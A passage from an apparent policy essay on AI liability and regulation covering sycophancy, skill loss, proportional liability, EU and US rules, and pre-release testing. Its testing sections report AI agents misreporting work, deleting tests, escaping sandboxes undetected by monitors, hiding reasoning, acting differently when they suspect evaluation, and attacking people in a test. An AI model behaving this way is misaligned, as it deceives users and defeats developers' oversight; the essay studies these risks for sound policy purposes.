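Many people would say the choice belongs to the user. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes that awareness of skill loss will make people think about which skills to keep and which they are willing to outsource. Some fears about lost skills also turn out to be mistaken. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years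 later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

This argument works well for someone who lets a chatbot write routine emails, because that person saves the time, bears the loss and can probably relearn the skill. It works less well when the loss falls on someone else. An endoscopist who relies on a detector has an easier day, but a missed growth harms the patient, who had no part in the decision.

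Whether an AI detector helps patients overall depends on how often it is on. Suppose that the detection rate rises by 7.6 percentage points when the detector is on, as it did for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, and falls by 6 points when it is off, as it did in Poland. A hospital that uses the detector in more than 44% of examinations would then find more growths overall. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different doctors and different measures. Experienced doctors in Norway showed no significant gain from the detector, so doctors like them would have no gain to offset any loss of skill.

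Delay weakens the argument further. People notice right away that AI saves them time, but they find out what they have forgotten only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The delay is longest when people never learn the skill at all. Eric Poon of Duke Health, also quoted by Tanner, asks how medical schools should train the next generation if AI can diagnose difficult cases better and more cheaply. A hospital could cut back that training now and see little change for 20 years, while doctors who learned without AI are still there to catch its mistakes. By the time those doctors retire, a patient harmed by the shortage of skill could blame dozens of hospitals, schools and software companies, but would have no way to show which of them had caused it.

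Autopilot created this problem in aviation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, without first having to decide whether the autopilot was defective.

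## Proposals to make liability reach further

A lawsuit requires an injured person, while the aviation regulator could act early without one. But legislatures and judges can change much of what the injured person has to prove. Each of the main proposals removes or replaces one part of an ordinary claim.

| Proposal | What it removes or replaces | What the claimant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Proof of carelessness | An injury, its cause and a loss |
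| Malfunction doctrine | Separate evidence of carelessness | Clearly flawed behaviour, an injury, its cause and a loss |
| Proportional liability | Proof that the model probably caused the injury | An injury, use of the model, a loss and a measured risk |
| Fixed statutory damages | Proof of the size of the loss | A breach of the statute and some injury from it |
| Return of profits | The claimant's loss | A recognised wrong and a profit from it |

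### Paying for harm without proof of carelessness

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous, as the law already treats blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Developers would then be liable for the kind of harm that makes the work dangerous, however careful they were. Weil thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. In a negligence case over AI, he expects courts to ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

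Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who worked with van der Merwe on the earlier paper, thinks this underestimates negligence. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that courts have sometimes treated a risk as too great to take at all. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In the cases he found, AI developers all argued that they took reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict.

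Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove how much flattery is too much. But strict liability covers only the dangers that make an activity abnormal, and a quarrel between relatives is hard to describe as one of those. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, limits its model bill to catastrophes (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that courts will impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

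Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial because it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would make the responsible company pay for their injuries and also for the larger risk that the incident revealed, since a more cunning system might have waited and done far more damage. If there were 1,000 such near misses for every disaster too large to insure, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the insurable limit, but only up to ten times the limit if there were ten.

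The manipulation in this example reaches court only because the drug made people ill. If the drug had been harmless, the system would still have manipulated the same people, but they would have had almost nothing to sue for. The false murder tip in Philadelphia was also a kind of warning, but it injured nobody, so a court would have had no award to increase.

### When the behaviour itself is the evidence

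An injured user may struggle to find an expert witness, because most people who understand advanced models work or have worked for the developers. Ramakrishnan notes that outside testers also depend on the developers for access to their models.

He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Many states already have a similar rule for defective products. Negligence law has an older one, *res ipsa loquitur*, for accidents that rarely happen unless someone has been careless.

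Ramakrishnan offers several possible tests of a malfunction:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.
- It violates a clear expectation of safety.
- It contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

Encouraging a suicide would probably meet all of them. Ordinary flattery fails the first and probably the second, but it might meet the third. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the woman whom ChatGPT encouraged to send her brother an angry message could show that the model departed from a published intention. She would still have to prove that its reply caused the quarrel and that the quarrel harmed her. If courts adopted this test, developers would also have a reason to publish vaguer intentions.

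Ramakrishnan also proposes widening the duty of care, which seldom covers distress or purely financial loss. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release an agent whose conduct would be fraud, or outrageous infliction of distress, if a person did it. He cites a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, because the bank knew or should have known of the risk. He argues that a developer is even closer to the wrongdoing than the bank was, because it made the agent.

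This could help a firm whose coding agent lied about its work, if the firm reasonably relied on the lie and lost money. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, partly because users might then sue when a company retires a model they are attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The wider duty therefore still doesn't cover flattery, since it is not a wrong when a person does it.

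A Rhode Island bill, S0358, went further. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that the bill would make developers pay for injuries to non-users if the same conduct by a person would be negligent or intentional. Courts would presume that the model had the state of mind the wrong required unless the developer disproved it, which would remove a large obstacle to a fraud claim over a model's false statement. The bill would not help the sister-in-law in the Christmas quarrel, because a person who tells a relative that he did nothing wrong has not been negligent.

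### A sixth of the claim for each of 120 people

Courts are already more flexible about causation than the 50% threshold suggests. In one case that Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain discovered that a crewman was missing and chose not to attempt a rescue. By then, nobody had seen the man for more than five hours, and nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

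Full damages are poorly suited to small added risks. In the invented example where a chatbot raises injuries from 100 to 120 in every 100,000 people, the developer pays for none of them under the ordinary rule, but full damages would make it pay for all 120, six times as many as the chatbot caused.

Proportional liability multiplies each claimant's loss by the probability of causation, which is 1 − 1/RR, or about 17% here. If each injury costs $60,000, each of the 120 people receives $10,000. The developer pays $1.2 million in total, which is exactly the cost of the 20 injuries it caused. The totals always match. If B people would be injured without the chatbot, B × RR are injured with it, and

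B × RR × (1 − 1/RR) = B × (RR − 1),

which is the number of extra injuries. The rule also prevents overpayment when the risk is large. If the chatbot raises injuries from 100 to 250, each person receives 60% of their loss, and the developer pays for 150 injuries instead of 250.

The rule compensates individuals inaccurately. Of the 120 people, 100 receive money for an injury the chatbot did not cause, and the other 20 receive only a sixth of what they lost. But the developer has the right incentive, because it pays for the harm it does.

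American law has some precedents. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES collect damages from its makers according to each company's share of the market. Many states also let patients collect damages for a chance of recovery they lost through a doctor's carelessness. The DES cases were easier in one respect than a claim that a chatbot caused someone's depression, because the women's rare cancers pointed strongly to the drug and the doubt was over who had made it, while in the chatbot case it is unclear whether any company's product was to blame.

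Proportional liability still requires a known injury, a known exposure and a measured risk. If there were a 3% probability that a chatbot caused a voter to change sides, the voter would still collect nothing, because a court would value the loss at zero. Chat logs can usually establish exposure, though a claimant may have to show which version they used and for how long.

Measuring the risk is harder. A randomized trial would have to follow roughly 430,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 120 injuries per 100,000 from 100. If a smaller study could only narrow the relative risk to between 1.05 and 1.35, each claim could be worth anywhere from about $2,900 to $15,600.

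Small awards also attract few lawyers. A lawyer's one-third share of a $10,000 award would not pay for the statistical evidence unless many claimants shared the cost. If only 12 of the 120 people claimed, the developer would pay a tenth of what it should.

### A fixed payment

A legislature can avoid disputes over the size of a loss by fixing the payment in advance. California did this in SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A person injured by a violation can claim their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can also seek a court order to stop the violation, and they can recover their lawyer's fees, which makes a $1,000 claim more practical to bring.

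SB 243 still requires the claimant to have suffered "injury in fact". Unlike California's general law on unfair business practices, it does not also require a loss of money or property, so a state court might accept distress as an injury. A user unaffected by the violation would have no claim.

The law's duties are narrow. An operator must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users it knows are minors, it must also take steps against sexual content and show a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. None of these duties concerns flattery, persuasion or false reports of work, so a chatbot could show every required reminder and still praise a user's bad plan.

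California expanded its protections for children in September 2026 with SB 1119. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

A legislature could attach a similar payment to a ban on covert promotion, but it would have trouble choosing the amount. If the maker of the shopping assistant that cost 100 million people $5 each had to pay each of them $1,000, it would owe $100 billion for $500 million of harm. A payment of $5 would match the harm, but few people would bother to claim it.

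*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers a fund that would compensate victims regardless of fault. The American programme for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. It has a list of injuries that count as vaccine injuries if they appear within a set time, such as four hours for a severe allergic reaction. Nobody could write such a list for the harms caused by flattery, because quarrels and bad investments do not follow a conversation after any typical interval.

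### Taking the profit instead

Courts can also base an award on what the defendant gained. A buyer's agent who takes a secret commission from the seller generally has to hand it over, even if the buyer paid a fair price. A bookseller whose chatbot secretly promotes sponsored books is in a similar position. At the rates Salvi and colleagues found, hidden promotion would bring 183,000 extra sales among a million shoppers. If the bookseller made an additional $2 on each, it would owe $366,000, and no one would have to identify which buyers the chatbot had swayed.

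This approach has some support in American courts. In 2020 a federal appeals court let Facebook users seek the profits the company made by tracking them on other websites after they logged out, even though the users had lost no money. The court relied on California law, which allows such claims without a matching loss. The Supreme Court decided *TransUnion* a year later, so other federal courts may be less willing to allow these claims.

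The claimant must still show a wrong, and courts rarely take profits from a defendant that was only careless. Courts could take profits from a company that deliberately concealed sponsorship, but probably not from one whose training accidentally produced flattery. A chatbot's maker is not normally the legal agent of its users, although a legislature could give it a duty of loyalty to them.

Companies might be able to measure the profit from flattery, because they already run A/B tests. If a flattering version kept 100,000 subscribers who would otherwise have left, each paying $20 a month, it earned an extra $2 million a month. But Anthropic gained nothing from the false murder tip, and a developer may gain nothing when a doctor's skill declines.

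Public authorities could also seek to recover companies' profits, though federal law limits this. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, could not recover money through the provision it had relied on for decades.

### Europe's two directives

The European Union has adopted several of these ideas in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still deciding whether it is one. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

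Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

The last resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

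The directive covers death, physical injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Depression that needs treatment could qualify, but a changed opinion, weaker judgment or distress after a family quarrel would not. Financial loss counts only when it follows from one of the listed harms, so a shopper who overpaid by $5 has no claim.

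Bad advice may also fall outside the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. The revised directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A chatbot's maker could cite this in its defence, and a claimant could answer that the defect was in the software that produced the advice.

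A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued over carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered any loss that national law recognised, including some purely financial losses and discrimination. People considering a suit over a high-risk AI system could have asked a court for evidence before they filed, which is when victims of deception most need it. If a developer had breached certain duties, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output.

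The withdrawal made little difference to claims about flattery. Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused their loss. The preamble also excluded cases where an AI only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, on the grounds that causation in such cases was no harder to prove than in cases without AI. Most general chatbots would not have counted as high-risk systems either.

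### What wider liability could cost

Developers do not collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to offer too little. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to hurt themselves, it would train the model to refuse far too often, depriving other users of useful information. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation according to the harm, rather than apply a single rule to all AI.

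Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits and leave developers to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy does not change what a company risks by answering a particular question. To do that, a subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which would take more expertise than governments are likely to have.

Liability for flattery could lead developers to make their models too cold. A company that was liable for every bad decision its model encouraged, but earned nothing extra from the good ones, would have reason to train the model not to encourage anyone. Pulipaka and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Gemini.

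Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued in AI Frontiers that it is too early to rely on lawsuits. He wrote that judges without technical expertise would set standards while norms were still forming, and that differing state laws would burden small companies most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that blocking state rules could leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about norms is especially strong for flattery, because researchers' tests give widely different estimates of how much of it there is.

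### A reason not to look

Ramakrishnan's main objection to relying on liability is that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm, a point he develops from his paper with van der Merwe. A company can present its research as proof that it was careful, but research showing that it knew of an injury can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of many other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators require them to test and report. AI developers have fewer such obligations.

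Proportional liability could give developers more reason not to study the harm their models cause. At the rates in the 120-injury example, 500 million users would suffer 600,000 injuries a year. Until someone measures the risk, no court can calculate the developer's share, so the developer pays nothing. A study that put the relative risk at 1.2 would support 600,000 claims of $10,000 each, or $6 billion. A developer that expected nobody else to look would be better off without the study, though one that expected outsiders to find the effect would want to know early so that it could correct the model.

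Supporters of strict liability can argue that it would give staff less reason to avoid writing memos that prove the company was careless. The company would have to pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so such a memo would add less to the damages it owes.

Ramakrishnan responds that the memo would still matter, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He adds that strict liability would make evidence of causation more dangerous to the company, since a claimant would need to prove little else. In his example, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers may have logs showing that a criminal used it in an attack, which victims will find much harder to prove if anyone can download the model. A jury might hold the riskier release against the developer under negligence, but strict liability would remove that restraint.

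For flattery and covert persuasion, the argument about causation is the more important one, because evidence of causation is what most claimants lack.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages or penalties on a developer that loses a suit in either of these situations:

- It did not discover and disclose the harm, or did not take reasonable steps to do so.
- It did not employ competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.

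Officers and directors could also have to pay personally after a catastrophe if the company had not hired such investigators. These penalties would give a developer a reason to look for harms that might lead to a successful suit. But they would have given OpenAI little reason to test for flattery in early 2025, because they would have applied only after a claimant won a case about it. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such changes would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

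### Immunity in exchange for audits

Haykel describes two bills from 2025 that would instead reduce liability in return for openness. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit AI developers. Developers that passed an audit would gain a defence against suits for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors their models made while licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, were using them. In return, developers would have to publish details of training data, known failures and design choices.

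Immunity gives developers much less reason to avoid looking for failures, because a finding can no longer support a suit. But Haykel warns that auditors who depend on developers for fees may compete by being lenient, and that an audit can be out of date within months. The attorney general might not have the expertise to notice either problem. Both schemes are voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

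The public would lose very little by giving up suits over flattery or covert persuasion, since almost none would succeed. For the same reason, immunity from these suits is worth little to developers, who want protection from the stronger suits, over suicides and delusions. Granting broad immunity in exchange for audits would therefore take claims away from bereaved families.

Haykel suggests narrower liability shields. One would cap damages, which would preserve some compensation and let developers know the most they could owe. Another would block suits by customers but allow suits by outsiders. Under the second, the husband in the Christmas quarrel could not sue. His sister-in-law could, but she would still have no injury that a court recognises.

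The scope of the audit matters as much as the extent of the legal protection it brings. Under SB 813, auditors would check for high-impact risks such as cyberattacks and catastrophes. A developer could therefore gain a defence against a lawsuit over a teenager's death even if no one had tested whether its model flattered its users.

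## Rules that require testing and disclosure before harm is shown

A legislature can also order developers to test their models without offering immunity in return. But the law must specify what to test for, and most laws on advanced AI address much larger dangers than flattery.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, no one may sell or use an AI system in the EU if it meets all of these conditions:

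- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect of the techniques is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

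The condition about people's decisions is the but-for test again, but an authority can meet it more easily than a private claimant can, because the ban also covers effects on groups. For example, the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is good evidence that hidden promotion changed the decisions of a group of shoppers, even though no single shopper could prove that it changed their own decision.

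The "significant harm" condition brings back much of the problem of proof. The Act's preamble explains it mainly as an important adverse effect on people's health or finances. Losing a dollar or two on an e-book hardly qualifies. A changed opinion counts only if it leads to a decision. A changed vote is a decision, but it doesn't normally harm the voter's health or finances. The Act also counts harm to "another person", so the sister-in-law in the Christmas quarrel would not be excluded just because she never used the chatbot, but a missing apology is unlikely to be significant harm.

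A developer can't escape the ban just by showing that it meant no harm. The European Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback, which is roughly how ChatGPT became so flattering in April 2025. But ordinary praise, given openly to someone who asked for an opinion, would still be hard to describe as a manipulative technique.

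The AI Act covers harms that build up over time, but in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the law will stop a chatbot from reinforcing someone's low mood over months or years, because each conversation seems insignificant. Krook also expects little from the Act's transparency rules, since the harm can occur even when people know they are talking to an AI.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

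The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public or society that come from the models' advanced capabilities. One way to comply is to follow the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

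The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Large-scale covert persuasion therefore falls within the Code even if it changes only people's beliefs.

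For each risk, a signatory works through several steps:

1. It describes how the model could cause the harm.
2. It tests the model with up-to-date methods.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the estimate with limits that it set for itself in advance.
5. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Signatories must usually let independent outsiders test the model too. The fourth step is the weak point, because a developer that considers a small shift in public opinion acceptable can set its limit to allow one.

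Flattery fits the definition less well, because a model that praises everyone's business plan as a by-product of its training is not distorting beliefs strategically. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. A conscientious developer could include sycophancy or loss of skill among them, but neither is one of the four risks it must assess.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

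The AI Office gained enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were only four months old in December 2026, and much of their effect will depend on how the Office interprets words like "strategic".

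### California's law and three bills in Congress

American rules concentrate on disasters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus forming around safety frameworks, documents in which developers publish their plans for managing risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires one from every developer of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

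- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

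A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. These definitions do not cover sycophancy, covert persuasion or loss of skill. They cover deception only when the developer is deceived, so they would not cover the coding agent that falsely told a user it had converted every test.

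The false murder tip in Philadelphia would not have counted either, because it injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic. Even if the tip had counted, the law would not have sped up the warning to the police, because Anthropic warned them well within 15 days of finding it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two federal bills and a discussion draft that Congress was considering by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

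| | Status | Who tests the model | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law | The developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal bill | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |

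Hashim and colleagues compare the three and mention no duty in any of them to test for flattery or persuasion. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that one campaigner praised for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to ArcaMax, while complaining that state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection. A regulator could stretch "dangerous" to cover a model that secretly influenced voters, but would have more trouble applying it to one that was too agreeable.

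The SAFE AI Act draft might cover some cases of deception in another way, by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The City of Philadelphia was a third party, but it would have had very little loss to claim. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers will have replaced their current models.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to start with disasters, since experts assigned to measure flattery would not be available to work on cyberattacks. In comments on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a release requirement is only as strong as the agency that carries it out. Under that framework, the agency is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which would need enough staff to keep pace with every major release.

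### How a pre-release test works

In a basic test for sycophancy, the developer sends the same set of messages, written to invite agreement, to the old and new versions of a model. A grader, usually another model, scores the replies against written rules, and the developer compares the two versions' scores.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, for example, reports how sycophantic the model's replies were in test conversations resembling real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, a 64% drop, where lower scores are better. In early measurements among actual users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

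OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward during training, which has a weakness similar to that of its April A/B test. A model rewarded for a low sycophancy score may learn to avoid phrases the grader scores as flattery while still taking the user's side. An outside test with a different grader would be better evidence.

Persuasion is more expensive to test because it requires people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a simple two-group experiment, researchers need about

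15.7 / d²

people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The overt argument about basic income had an effect of 0.36, which takes about 121 people per group to detect. Eight weeks of covert remarks had an effect of 0.034, which takes about 13,600. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces the number, but a developer about to release a model is unlikely to wait eight weeks for the answer. It can more easily check whether the model inserts slanted remarks at all, without measuring how much they persuade anyone.

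To test for deception, researchers build a situation in which they know the truth, such as a coding task that cannot be completed honestly, and see what the agent reports. They can also test whether an agent can avoid a monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), asking models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a second AI watched their actions.

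A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the results for the most weakly protected sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and had asked it to escape, so the result shows the model's ability to escape rather than its inclination to do so.

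Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the previous best was about six minutes. Researchers could tell that the coding agent knew it had deleted a test because it mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. An agent that needs to write less could deceive subtly without leaving such evidence.

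### When a model suspects a test

In another of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how they treat real users.

The 96% figure does not show that this happened. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even that conclusion may not change what it does next. The figure also comes from a single test, and it would mean less if the model had the same thought in most ordinary conversations. Other evidence suggests that the thought would be much rarer there. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that looked inside a Claude model for signs that it recognised a test, and found them in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations.

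Evidence on how testing affects behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse.

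*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. The result may not contradict OpenAI's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

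Anthropic looks for this problem in its pre-release audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether the influence made the model look better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator refused to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

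A failed test is still informative. UK AISI investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned test, often reasoning that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model gave invalid justifications for this belief and frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation. A regulator could therefore reasonably act on a failed test while giving less weight to a passed one.

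Sycophancy tests may be easier to disguise than tests of agents, because most chatbot conversations don't need a simulated computer system. But a message that obviously invites undeserved praise looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one may become more critical during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a given test, which could help testers replace the obvious ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also changed a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders can do that only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

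### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

An evaluator that offends a developer may lose its access, and perhaps its fee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often see only the finished model, shortly before release, although some of the most serious problems arise much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It is starting to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The extra access would help evaluators find the causes of flattery, which often lie in choices about rewards and training data that evaluators can't see from the finished model.

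Employee-level access does not make an evaluator independent. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, published by Politico in October 2026, would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who warns, as Haykel does, that auditors would compete to be lenient. Supporters of private auditing think competition can work if auditors are accountable for real-world outcomes, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants a market of independent verifiers held to that standard. Such accountability would be difficult for flattery, because few of the bad outcomes come to light.

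In a letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, ask for audits to be mandatory and independent. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five leading developers. The draft SAFE AI Act takes this approach.

Changing who pays the auditor can also help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI evaluators could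 work under similar rules, though it is harder to recheck whether a reply was too flattering than to recheck a pollution reading.

### Who decides which beliefs are damaged?

In the United States, rules on persuasion may conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very difficult for the government to restrict speech because of its viewpoint. Most persuasion is lawful, even when it is one-sided. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Judges have not settled how far this protects a chatbot's output, but a law that penalized a company because its model made users more conservative or more liberal would probably be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

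Disclosure requirements are more likely to survive a legal challenge, but courts can still block them. The government can often make businesses reveal plain facts about what they sell. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that those parts required more than facts because they made companies take positions on contested subjects. A rule requiring AI companies to publish "how our model harms public understanding" could fail for the same reason.

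Even where the Constitution allows such rules, officials may abuse them. An agency empowered to decide which beliefs AI has degraded could start with those its government dislikes. In July 2025, after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The attorney general suggested that the chatbots' answers might be deceptive under consumer-protection law. The same month, an executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, terms that another government could interpret very differently.

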